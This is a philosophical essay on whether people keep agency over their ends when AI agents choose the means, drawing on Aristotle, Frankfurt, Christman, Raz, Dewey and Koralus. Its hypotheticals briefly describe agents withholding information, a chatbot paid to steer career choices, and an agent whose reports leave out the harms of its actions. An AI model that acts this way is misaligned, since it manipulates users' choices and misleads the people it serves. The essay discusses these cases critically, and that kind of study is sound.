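# Human agency over ends and means when AI acts for people

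## Ends, means and what it is to delegate

Human agency is people's capacity to set their own ends and act to bring them about. AI agents are systems that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal someone has given them. They now do a good deal of the acting on people's behalf, such as booking travel, making payments, writing software and answering letters. A common proposal is that people should choose the ends, and AI should choose and carry out the means. It is disputable whether people who lived by that rule would still be running their own lives. The answer depends partly on facts about people and partly on what "end" and "means" cover.

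*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary morning for a woman called Maya. Her AI agent has answered her landlord, found her a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding, spotted a subscription she forgot to cancel and suggested a dinner that would use up some old vegetables. She approves all of it, but hesitates when the agent offers to write up her therapy journal from her notes, change her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay. Some of her hesitation is about mistakes, such as a wrong dose that could hurt her, and a more reliable agent would remove that part. But even if the agent turned her notes into a flawless journal entry, she might still feel that writing it had been the point.

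### Ends and means

An end is what a person acts to achieve, and a means is what they do or use to achieve it. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. Giving up smoking is the end, and the means include no longer buying cigarettes and spending less time around smokers.

Ends stack up. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, observed that people make bridles for the sake of riding, and that cavalrymen ride for the sake of strategy, whose own end is victory. He thought the stack had to stop somewhere, because if people chose everything for the sake of something further, their desires would have nothing to rest on. A final end is where it stops: something a person wants for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. Someone may want a promotion for the salary, the salary for a house near her sister, and to live near her sister for no further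 reason. ("Final" has nothing to do with permanence. People drop final ends, sometimes after decades.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts more than causes as means. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, while registering for a conference is only a precondition of attending. A vaccination helps a pupil finish the school year by preventing an illness that might have got in the way. Playing one measure of a sonata is a constitutive means to playing the sonata, which is to say that it is part of the end itself. Visiting a friend is also a constitutive means to keeping up the friendship.

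Constitutive means matter for delegation because they are hard to replace. Someone who wants a room lit loses nothing if a timer switches on the light instead of a finger. But a pianist who wants to play a sonata hasn't played it if somebody else plays the measures. Aristotle drew a related distinction between ends that are activities and ends that are products separate from the activity. Other people can build a ship for someone who wants to have one, but they can't do the building for someone who wants to build it personally.

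Many ends are also too vague to act on. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, mention people who want to succeed in their careers, or to be loyal to their friends, without a clear idea of what either would require. Before they can ask which means are best, they have to make the end more definite, which is called specification. A man who wants to get fit has to settle whether he means running a half-marathon or getting up the stairs without stopping. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that this kind of reflection has no straightforward test of success and often no clear stopping point. It is also hard to classify as reasoning about either means or ends, because choosing the half-marathon looks as much like deciding what fitness will be as like choosing a means to it.

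### Acting through others

To delegate is to give another person or system the authority to act on one's behalf. A homeowner who gives an estate agent the keys and a lowest acceptable price has delegated the sale, while one who only asks what the house is worth has taken advice. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts, because it also assigns responsibility for the outcome.

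People delegated long before there were computers. The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished three ways in which people exercise agency. They act directly on what they can control themselves; they act through a proxy, getting someone with more knowledge or resources to secure what they want; and they act collectively, pooling their efforts. For example, a mother treats her son's fever at home, takes him to a doctor when it doesn't pass, and joins other parents to keep the local clinic open. People today have to rely on proxies for many things because nobody has time to master everything. But Bandura warned that people who rely on proxies may never develop their own competence, and that their security then depends on someone else's skill and goodwill.

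Economists have studied a different difficulty with proxies, the principal-agent problem, which arises when the person doing the work has different motives from the person who assigned it. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the person doing the work may then withhold information and act against the original intent. Much of the worry about AI agents is similar, because it concerns whether the system will do what the user meant. The drawback Bandura describes is separate, because it arises even when the proxy is perfectly loyal and skilful.

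Each of these two troubles can make the other worse. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) consider a person whose AI assistant does the shopping, writes the emails and helps the children with their homework, all at least as well as the person would. They suggest that this person might lose skills and social ties, and might begin to doubt whether they are in a position to question the assistant. It would then be hard for them to notice if the assistant stopped acting in their interests.

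### What an AI agent takes on

Definitions of "AI agent" are broadly similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act with little or no human oversight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the system pursues it with tools such as a memory, a web browser and an interface for operating a computer. Chai and Railton give the example of an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. It might look up what is showing, read the reviews, recall what the user has liked before and pay. The agent would then also have chosen the film, which many people would consider the interesting part of the task.

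This happens all the time, and Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that it is unavoidable. Older software had a fixed set of operations. AI agents take short, vague instructions, so the user hands over discretion along with the job. The agent interprets the request, plans the work, chooses the actions and decides what to report back. The user's wishes can be lost at any of these steps.

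On Chai and Railton's account, agency itself is a bundle of seven capacities that come in degrees. An agent can:

- represent its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do;
- have goals and direct its resources at them;
- attach expected values to its options;
- choose among those options;
- plan, and monitor its own progress;
- learn when results differ from what it expected;
- do all this more or less without outside control, which they call autonomy.

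A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little agency by this count, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner. This sense of "agency" is broader than the one that applies to people, since a vacuum cleaner doesn't set its own ends. "Autonomy" also means less here than it does for people, who are autonomous when they govern themselves by their own ends and judgments. The philosopher Philipp Koralus contrasts this personal autonomy with agency because help that makes someone more effective can also steer them.

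Chai and Railton note that people mostly set the goals of present AI agents, leaving the systems free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. The idea of agency doesn't require goals to be set from outside. Humans and other animals revise their end goals as well as their plans, which lets them adapt when circumstances change. On learning, the sixth capacity, Chai and Railton treat every action as a kind of experiment, because it can turn out differently than the agent expected. When an AI agent acts for someone, the agent gets that feedback first, and the person who set the goal may get it only through the agent's report.

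### The case for dividing the labour

The argument for the division of labour starts from the fact that nobody can write out in advance every step of a sizeable task. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless to the public if the rider had to specify each manoeuvre. It also sometimes has to brake or swerve before it could consult anyone. So the rider supplies an end (the airport) and perhaps some constraints (by nine, no toll roads), and the car finds the means.

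A defender would add that the rider has given up nothing she cared about. She wanted to be at the airport, and the turns mattered to her only because they led there. If the car drives better than she does, she is more likely to arrive, and so she has more of what the economist Amartya Sen calls effective power, which is getting what one would choose, whoever carries it out. She still decides whether to travel, where to go and whether to turn back halfway. She also gains the hour she would have spent driving. Passengers trust pilots and patients trust surgeons on much the same terms, and few people think of those passengers and patients as having given up control of their lives.

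This argument works well for taxis because an airport is a definite place, following the route plainly gets the rider there, and she knows as soon as she gets out whether the car took her to the right place. Many other tasks are less clear-cut. Tomašev and colleagues mention a request for a compelling logo, where success is a matter of preference and the client has to keep coming back to say what they want. Chai and Railton see a trade-off even with the taxi, since a vehicle with enough autonomy to do its work is under less human control.

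### A daughter, her father and an agent

Consider a woman whose father was widowed a year ago. She wants him to be less lonely, but she lives two hours away and works full time. She delegates the task to an AI agent, with a monthly budget and an instruction not to make him feel managed. The agent books outings for him, drafts her messages to him for her approval, and schedules their calls.

At least one company already sells a starker service, inTouch, which phones the parent in the child's place, chats in a synthetic voice about the parent's day and hobbies, and sends the child a summary with a label such as "neutral mood". A reporter tried it for 404 Media's *I Tested The AI That Calls Your Elderly Parents*, and the reporter's own mother said she would feel terrible if her child used it. The daughter in the example is harder to judge because she still makes her own calls.

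She chose the end and can call the whole thing off, but it is less clear how much else she decides. The goal of making her father "less lonely" needed specifying. It could mean more company, company he likes better, more time with her in particular, or someone to talk to about his wife. The agent acted on the first of these when it booked a bridge club and a coach trip. Did she choose that reading by not objecting? If she taps "approve" on a warm message that she would never have thought to write, is it her message? Her father also has ends of his own, and nobody has asked him about them yet.

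Even the end she started with can be read in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "end" sometimes refers to an action, such as illuminating a room, and sometimes to a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. The difference matters little for lamps, but it matters for her father. His being less lonely is a state of affairs that a bridge club can bring about, whereas keeping him company is something she does, and her calls and visits are constitutive means to it. She may well have wanted both without distinguishing them.

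We can ask whether the end is hers, whether it comes about, and whether she had a part in bringing it about. The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose the agent had noticed the gaps between her calls and proposed the goal itself, and she agreed to it between meetings. Her father might become much happier, but it would still be doubtful whose end this was. Or suppose the goal was hers from the start, and the bridge club went so well that she and her father now hardly speak. Or suppose she ignores the agent and drives over every Sunday, and he is as lonely as before. Something similar happens with real agents. Mittal and colleagues cite earlier work on "delegation regret", in which users regretted that an agent had overstepped its authority even though they rated the final result a success.

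Whether an end is hers depends first on what makes an end a person's own, which is a question for philosophy. Experiments can then test whether dealing with an AI system changes what people want. Asking them isn't enough, since someone whose wants had shifted might sincerely report the new ones as their own. Whether the end comes about is the easiest of the three questions to measure, though people often measure it badly. In CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*, officials at the state's Office for the Aging credit companion robots and similar technology with a 95% reduction in loneliness and isolation among the older adults who use it. The figure comes from the agency that runs the programme, the story mentions no comparison group, and it is unclear whether loneliness fell by 95% or 95% of users reported some improvement. Even if the figure is accurate,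 it doesn't show what any user's daughter did. Surveys give some evidence about whether she had a part. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults to rate tasks they might give to an AI agent, and worry that automation would make a task less fulfilling was associated with wanting less of it automated. So people seem to care about doing some things themselves, at least when they imagine giving them up. To find out what they actually lose, researchers have to compare people who did a task with people who handed it over. They can also use formal models to define precisely how far a person's own actions could still have changed the result.

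## Philosophical arguments: what makes an end a person's own

A bookkeeper who is bored with his work tells a chatbot about his savings, his school record and the six months he spent looking after his grandmother, and asks what he should do with his life. The chatbot suggests nursing. He likes the idea and enrols, and a year later he wants to be a nurse as much as he has ever wanted anything. Is that end his own?

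Philosophers treat this as a question about personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the conditions they have proposed for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions require capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions require that the desires someone acts on really be their own. The bookkeeper is competent by ordinary standards, so the dispute about him is mostly over authenticity.

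### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting a drug is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that craving is a second-order one. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason cleverly about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

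Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the craving. The first hates his addiction, and when he gives in he can truthfully say that the force moving him was not his own. The second is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The third is delighted to be an addict and would revive the craving if it faded. The craving would move him whether or not he endorsed it, but Frankfurt holds that by endorsing it he has made it his own.

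The bookkeeper passes this test because he wants to be a nurse and is glad that he does. He needn't have thought hard about it, because Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously. The chatbot's part doesn't count against him either, because Frankfurt thinks it is coherent for someone else to be responsible for a person's having the will he wants.

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. If the bookkeeper's wish to nurse isn't enough to make nursing his own end, it is unclear why his gladness about that wish should be. A third-order desire could endorse the second, but it would need endorsing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and answered that a person who commits himself decisively to a desire has thereby decided that no further question about it remains. Watson thought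 this arbitrary. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He then appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance to the motive. This stops the regress, because being untroubled isn't a further desire that needs endorsing, but a flattering, well-timed suggestion could also leave someone untroubled.

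Watson's own proposal suits the bookkeeper better. He pointed out that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires to back. The bookkeeper typed roughly the first question. On Watson's account, a person's values are the ends and principles he would say make up a good and defensible life when he is calm and not deceived. If the bookkeeper can explain in such a moment why nursing is worth doing, he values it, though the explanation may also have come from the chatbot.

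Gerald Dworkin tried to address that possibility directly. In Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), a person is autonomous when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and his identification meets certain procedural constraints. Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999) quotes a version in which nothing may influence the identification in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin put no limit on what the person might end up wanting, and he accepted that someone could autonomously choose to live at other people's command. His condition at least makes that evening with the chatbot relevant. However, it is hard to say which influences make an identification alien. Flattery might, but it is less clear whether a vivid description of life on a ward would, or a failure to mention the pay. Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not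 be autonomous.

### How the person came by the end

Everyone gets their ends from somebody else, so the fact that the bookkeeper got the end of nursing that way isn't enough to show that it isn't his own. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) begins by granting that no person is self-made and that people's values can always be explained by influences on their development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) concludes that a theory therefore has to separate influences that merely play a part in self-government from those that undermine it. It also points out that someone who follows advice is acting on her own judgment that she should follow it.

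John Christman looked to the past because a manipulator can manufacture harmony in the present. A thorough enough brainwasher could leave his victim with desires that fit together perfectly, and they might go on fitting together for the rest of the victim's life. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the test that Christman proposed. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

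- they did not resist its development when they attended to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if they had attended;
- their lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of something that inhibits self-reflection;
- the reflection involved was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

If the bookkeeper learned that the chatbot suggested nursing because he had written so warmly about his grandmother, he would probably not mind. But a chain of private hospitals might instead have paid for the chatbot to recommend nursing to people who sounded lonely. If he would have resisted on learning this, the end fails Christman's test, even though he is equally contented in both cases. Frankfurt's original test gives the same result for both, because it depends only on his current desires.

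A weakness of the test is that it depends on what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admitted that accidental factors could change the result. The bookkeeper, for example, might have been in a bad mood that day. Christman also admitted that someone can love being able to play the piano and hate the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught them. Likewise, the bookkeeper could be furious about the hospitals' payment and still love the wards. Christman left both problems open. One answer to the second is that an end can acquire a new history. If the bookkeeper finds out about the payment, thinks it over and stays for reasons he has discovered while nursing, the end has become his in a way it wasn't before.

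Christman argued that for any process of forming choices, however odd, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. So a user who knowingly decides to let a chatbot pick his career might well pass Christman's test for autonomy, and that seems right for one decision. But the Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career* describes suggestions that run from the next word to the next career move to the next purpose, each of which seems harmless to accept. Autonomy with respect to a single desire is different from autonomy as a person. Someone could adopt fifty suggestions, pass the test on each, and still get very little practice at working out what he wants.

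### Raz's conditions

Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* is about whole lives. Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that, for Raz, an autonomous person is part author of his own life, which he shapes through successive decisions. This requires an adequate range of options, independence from coercion and manipulation, and the mental abilities to reason, plan and be aware of oneself.

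Raz illustrated the second condition with two people who fail it. The Man in the Pit has only trivial choices, and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing except staying alive. An adequate range of options needs some variety, including choices with long-term consequences, and the need to protect the life a person already has must not dictate what they choose. If the bookkeeper will lose his home unless he retrains by spring, his options may have been inadequate before he opened the chatbot.

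Critics disagree about how demanding this requirement is. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that adequacy is much more demanding than people usually assume, and that some people need access to immoral options to have it. Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls too strong. But Burra notes that for Raz a life can be autonomous without being valuable. Raz's conditions can therefore help decide whether the bookkeeper is the author of his career, whatever one thinks about the value of autonomy in pursuit of bad ends.

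On independence, Raz held that manipulation invades a person's autonomy even if it removes none of their options. His view can therefore apply to the chatbot, which has left carpentry and teaching as open to the bookkeeper as before. But Raz contrasted intentional interference with natural conditions that leave someone facing the same choice, and a chatbot's steering can fall between the two. If a company tuned the system to favour hospitals that pay, somebody has interfered. If training merely left the system with a tendency to recommend caring jobs to anyone who mentions a relative, nobody intended the steering, though its effect on him would be the same. Christman's test handles this second case better because it depends on the process, not on anyone's intentions.

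The bookkeeper also asked, which counts in his favour. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* contrasts language models, which people usually have to consult, with feeds that offer recommendations unprompted. But the same essay warns that when options arrive already composed, the user is left only to choose among them. The bookkeeper chose from such options, so he never found out what he would have come up with himself.

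### Koralus's dilemma

Philipp Koralus considers what happens when people take this kind of help all the time. He uses "agency" to mean the ability to take effective means to one's ends. This is narrower than the usual sense, which also includes setting the ends. By "autonomy" he means self-rule, or ownership of one's judgments about what is true and what to do.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that agency and autonomy are coming into conflict. Modern life presents people with more choices than they can think through, and AI can help them choose. People who refuse the help lose agency, because they fall behind those who accept it, perhaps until they lose faith in their ability to get anything done. In a lecture published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture*, he adds that the gains grow as people hand over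 higher-level judgments. Asking an agent to polish a cover letter saves an hour, while asking it to find a better job and work out what "better" involves might save months. People who want to be effective therefore have a reason to keep handing over higher-level judgments. If they do, they lose autonomy, because at some point what looks like their judgment is no longer theirs, and they are living by what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

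The argument is weakest at the top of the chain. People are effective only relative to some end, so an AI that replaced all of a person's ends could hardly make him better at reaching the ones he had. But people seldom hand over an end outright. The bookkeeper wanted a satisfying life, which was too vague to act on, and the chatbot made it specific. Nearly everyone has ends that vague, so Koralus's slope can extend far up the chain without anyone telling a machine to choose their ends.

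### The case against nudging

One might object that there is no dilemma because AI could steer people towards what is good for them and leave every option open. Koralus treats this as a new version of nudging, which changes what people do without changing the choices available to them. The standard example is an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default and lets them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended nudges as inevitable, since every choice is framed in some way. Koralus replies that researchers have had to work hard to find frames that reliably shift choices, and that an unplanned frame is no more a nudge than an unplanned old town is urban planning. He accepts that some defaults are useful, because nobody can consider everything.

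His main objection is that defaults can hinder learning. A default that suits people today can leave them less able to notice when it stops suiting them. Employees in Europe and America once did well by taking the pension they were given, but that habit became a bad one when pensions changed. AI would make this problem worse by influencing far more decisions. People partly discover what they value by making choices, so a system that helps with most of those choices could change the standards by which its users judge things, including whether to keep using it. Personalised nudges are also hard to contest in public, because people who each get a different nudge have no common experience to complain about.

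Suppose a chatbot nudged the bookkeeper towards nursing because people like him tend to be happy in it, and he is happy as a nurse. Koralus's argument about learning gives a reason to worry about how he will cope with his next big choice, but it doesn't show that nursing isn't his own end. Whether nudged people become worse at adapting is an empirical question.

### Inquiry as the way out

Koralus would rather have AI that inquires with people, on the model of a philosophical conversation. Suppose someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A questioner asks about a man who looks at a stopped watch at noon and correctly concludes that it is noon. Most people decide that the man doesn't know the time, and they revise their view of knowledge using their own judgment, even though someone else raised the question. Koralus generalises this as erotetic equilibrium, a state in which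 a person's judgments would hold up under any of an appropriate range of questions. If a question helps someone towards that state, the resulting view is still their own. A banner telling a hurried diner what is popular nearby probably doesn't help them towards it, because fear of missing out wouldn't survive reflection as a reason.

A chatbot built along these lines would have behaved like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions without trying to win them over. It might have asked the bookkeeper whether he enjoyed the caring or being needed, and how he copes without sleep. If he still wanted to go into nursing after considering these questions, he would have a much better claim to that goal as his own than if he had simply liked the sound of it.

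A problem remains if nursing and carpentry would both hold up under every question he ought to consider. Whichever one the chatbot happens to mention first has a head start, and more questioning won't remove it. Koralus's view permits this, since he says that people enjoying dinner with friends aren't obliged to wonder about a lovelier table elsewhere. An aunt who suggests nursing gives it the same head start, but only with a few nephews, whereas a popular chatbot could do so with millions of people. Koralus wants a marketplace of competing systems, which would divide this influence among them but not eliminate it.

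Competition between users is a further difficulty, because a person who lets an agent decide may still outpace one who stops to answer its questions, and the dilemma began with people who had too little time to think. Koralus tries to keep the burden small by asking people only to respond to questions when they arise, not to go looking for them. His proposal explains how someone can accept help with an end and still own it. Trials of question-asking assistants would have to test whether people under pressure would choose that kind of help.

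### Whether AI needs autonomy too

Sophists ask questions too, and Koralus thinks their aim, rather than any particular sequence of questions, separates them from philosophers. He concludes that an assistant can support someone's truth-seeking only if it seeks truth itself, which requires significant autonomy. In the Institute for Ethics in AI lecture, he suggests that AI may need some autonomy if people are to keep theirs.

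The first step is doubtful. A printed list of questions for career changers isn't seeking anything, yet it could still help the bookkeeper. Koralus himself allows that merely observing something unexpected can change a person's view while leaving it their own. But a list can't detect that the bookkeeper keeps dodging the question about money. To detect that, an adviser has to form its own view of what is true and be able to disagree with both him and the company that built it. So there is a decent case for giving the assistant independent judgment, but a much weaker one for giving it ends of its own, which would add another party whose ends might conflict with his. Even independent judgment is hard to reconcile with Koralus's other requirement that users own and control their systems, because a user who can configure his assistant as he likes can configure it to agree with him.

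### Value capture

People can also lose an end without anyone steering them. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up caring about step counts, or a student comes to university to understand things and ends up caring about grades. Nguyen objects that these people have taken their values ready-made from an outside source and stopped adjusting them to fit their own lives.

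When someone uses a step count as a tool and ignores it on days when she goes swimming, it is fair to defend the score by saying that it motivates her and that she is entitled to prefer it. In value capture, she skips the swim because it won't register. She may happily endorse this, so Frankfurt's test may not identify the problem. Christman's might, if she would have objected to the change had she noticed it happening. Koralus's probably would, since asking whether she is any healthier is enough to reveal the problem.

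AI agents need some measure of success to track their progress. An agent helping the bookkeeper become a nurse might use the number of applications sent or the starting salary. If it pursues salary and lands him in a clinic he dislikes, the task was badly specified, but his end hasn't changed. He can complain that this isn't what he meant. Value capture occurs when he stops complaining because he has come to judge his own career by salary. This is more likely when the agent's reports are his main evidence of progress, and when the measure changes every week but the end takes years to achieve. The number of outings could have the same effect on the daughter whose agent arranges them for her father. A good test is how the person responds when the measure stops tracking the end. If her father goes out more but is no less lonely, and she tells the agent to change course, the end is still hers.

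### Where the tests agree

None of these philosophers would deny that the bookkeeper's end is his own merely because a chatbot suggested it. Advice gives him something to assess, and he can endorse it, look into where it came from or question it until he is satisfied. They would all deny that an end was his own if it moved him without involving his judgment, as the craving moves Frankfurt's unwilling addict. They disagree about influences that shape his judgment itself and leave him sincerely endorsing the result. Under Frankfurt's original test, the resulting end still counts as his own, but Dworkin, Christman and Koralus each try to rule out at least some of these influences. For those three, it matters a good deal whether the bookkeeper could find out why the chatbot suggested nursing, and whether he would still want to be a nurse once he knew.

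## Philosophical arguments: can ends be chosen apart from means?

The daughter who wants her widowed father to be less lonely thought of that end herself, and it would probably pass any of the tests for being her own. She has left the means, from the bridge club to the wording of her messages, to an AI agent. If choosing an end is separate from choosing the means to it, she has done her part and only has to check that the agent does the rest well. If not, the agent has also been doing some of the work of choosing her end.

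### Why they might be separate

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people deliberate about how to achieve their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor takes the aim of healing for granted and works backwards, asking what would bring healing about, and what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle also held that people call in others to help them deliberate about important matters, and that what a person's friends can do is in a sense within his own power, because the action starts with him.

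This seems to permit delegation, though how much depends partly on the translation. An older English version has people deliberating "not on ends, but means". A newer one has them deliberating about whatever "conduces to the end", which more easily includes constitutive means, such as playing one measure as part of playing a sonata. The doctor is also a weaker example than he seems, because he may take healing for granted while seeing patients and still wonder at night whether to give up medicine. Aristotle also says that people give up the search when they find no possible means, so even for him a fact about means can be a reason to stop pursuing an end.

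David Hume is the other source of the idea. Finlay's *Against All Reason?* (2023) describes him as holding that reason's only practical use is to serve desire, for instance by working out how to get what someone wants. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines the general doctrine, instrumentalism, as the view that people can choose means more or less rationally but that their ends can't be rational or irrational. Scholars dispute whether Hume himself held it. Elijah Millgram's *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991) attacks the doctrine but explains its appeal. Someone defending a decision seems to have nothing to cite except what she already wants.

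Instrumentalism denies that reason can fault a person for what she ultimately wants. This seems to suit AI agents, with people supplying the wants and machines the reasoning, but that division of labour depends on a different claim, that a person can finish settling what she wants before anyone starts on the means. An instrumentalist can doubt that claim. Fehige proposes that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased on fully representing it to herself. The daughter is pleased at the thought of her father being less lonely, but she hasn't pictured him on a coach full of strangers on the way to a garden centre. Until she does, she may not know whether she wants this for him.

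### Making a vague end definite

Aurel Kolnai titled his 1962 answer to Aristotle "Deliberation Is of Ends". In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan lists him among the few philosophers who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. A choice between two painkillers makes the idea more plausible. If one works better and they are otherwise alike, a patient only has to find out which one it is. But if the better one makes her drowsy, she has to decide how much she cares about being alert, which she can't learn from facts about the drugs.

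Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguished two kinds of means that Aristotle's phrase could cover. A causal means, such as a cloak for keeping warm, serves an end that is already settled. When the means is constitutive, the end may still need to be specified. For example, someone who wants an interesting holiday has to work out what would count as an interesting holiday that they could actually take. Wiggins thought Aristotle also saw specifying the end as an intellectual problem that calls for practical wisdom.

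In *Specifying ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) treats specifying as a relation between two ends, which differs both from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding a means. The specific end fills in details that the vague one left open, such as what, when, how and by whom, so that anyone who achieves the specific end has also achieved the vague one. Sylvan adapts Richardson's example of a diner who wants something light and vegetarian. She sees that the menu has one such dish, a salad, thinks it would be very nice, and orders it. She now wants the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something light.

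The argument against separating ends from means then goes as follows:

1. Many ends are too vague to act on.
2. People make them definite largely by considering particular things they could do.
3. The definite end then guides what they do next.
4. So whoever selects among the particular things partly settles what the end is.

If the daughter had looked for options herself and come across a bereavement group, she might have realised that nobody, including her, had talked to her father about her mother since the funeral. Her end would then have become something like "Dad should have someone to talk to about Mum". The agent also found the group, but ranked it below the bridge club because her father used to play cards, and the daughter never saw it. By booking the club, the agent also settled who would keep him company, one of the details on Richardson's list.

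A defender of the division of labour can accept all this and divide the work differently. Sylvan argues that specifying an end isn't instrumental reasoning. When someone knocks before entering a flatmate's room, knocking is what respecting his privacy amounts to on that occasion, rather than a device for producing privacy. So people could keep specifying their ends and leave the causal work to AI, and the agent would show the daughter her options and ask. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed something similar for a different reason. Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that Russell worries about the King Midas problem, the difficulty of stating an objective precisely enough that a machine won't cause harm by pursuing it. He wants machines to be uncertain about people's objectives so that they have an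 incentive to ask before acting.

This is a good reply, but it rescues only a version of the proposal in which the daughter does more than type one sentence. A machine can't uncover the details of an end that nobody has specified yet, however cleverly it asks, and she may have no answer until she sees some options. If the agent cuts forty options to four, it has already done some of the specifying. Richardson's earlier *Rational Deliberation of Ends* adds that a person's other ends affect how best to specify any one of them, and the agent knows only those she has mentioned. Wright and Sparks go further than Russell and want machines to judge for themselves which ends are good. That might protect her father from a foolish plan, but she would do even less of the specifying.

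### Finding out what an end costs

John Dewey thought that people don't fully know what their end is until they know how they would reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross on is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Once she sees what getting to the lake would involve, she decides that she doesn't much want to go after all.

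Dewey's "ends-in-view" are consequences a person foresees and uses to guide what she is doing now, as a sailor uses the thought of a harbour to steer. In Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), an aim starts as a wish and becomes an aim only when someone works it out in terms of the means available. Many people had dreamed of light without oil or lamps, but for Dewey it remained a dream until Edison studied how such light occurs and assembled the means of producing it. Dewey also warned against fixing on one welcome consequence and ignoring the rest. He compared this to holding a finger close to the eye and concluding that it is bigger than the mountain behind it.

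He argues that whether an end is worth having depends on what it takes to get it and on what else follows, and that people learn much of this only by working out the means or trying them. If so, someone who fixes her end beforehand has judged it on too little information.

Suppose the agent fills the father's week by writing repeatedly to his brother, who now visits every Tuesday and tells the family that he was pestered into it. The coach trips leave the father worn out for two days. The daughter's monthly report gives only the number of outings, so it includes neither fact. If she had made the calls herself, she would have heard her uncle sigh, and she might have wondered whether her father needed a full week.

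But perhaps she needed only the information, not the work of getting it. The walker could have sent someone ahead to look at the ditch. If the agent had reported the tiredness and the uncle's complaints, the daughter could have thought again without making any calls. Some burdens also disappear when a machine does the work. Comparing forty coach companies would once have taken her an evening, and she isn't misjudging her end by ignoring a burden that nobody now has to bear. One could also object that Dewey confuses an end with a plan for reaching it, since the daughter wanted her father to be less lonely before she knew of any way to help. Dewey partly concedes this, accepting that deliberation always rests on some things a person simply holds dear at the time, though she may question them later.

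A report can easily include a fee, and it can include tiredness if someone thinks to ask, but it can't tell the daughter how much each of these matters to her. Dewey's example of a man buying a suit shows why. The man usually cares more about price and durability than style, but he needs this suit for job interviews. He can't tell how much style should count until he has particular suits in front of him and thinks about what he will use them for. In the same way, the daughter may not know how to weigh her father's peace and quiet against his company until she has watched him after a coach trip.

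### Willing and wishing

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Immanuel Kant held that anyone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means within their power, insofar as they are rational. On his account, willing an end involves more than wishing for it, since people can wish for things without doing anything about them. He called an imperative hypothetical if it presents an action as necessary for getting something else that a person wills.

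Christine Korsgaard holds that taking the means to one's ends is part of what acting is. Her *How We Can Be Free* (2024) argues that every rational being is obliged to take the means to the ends they will, whatever those ends are. Someone who has made health her end and needs exercise to be healthy ought to exercise. Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008) grounds this obligation in the person's own autonomy. Wallace's *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001) agrees that nobody has to take the means to something they merely happen to desire, but adds that people can commit themselves to ends they don't endorse.

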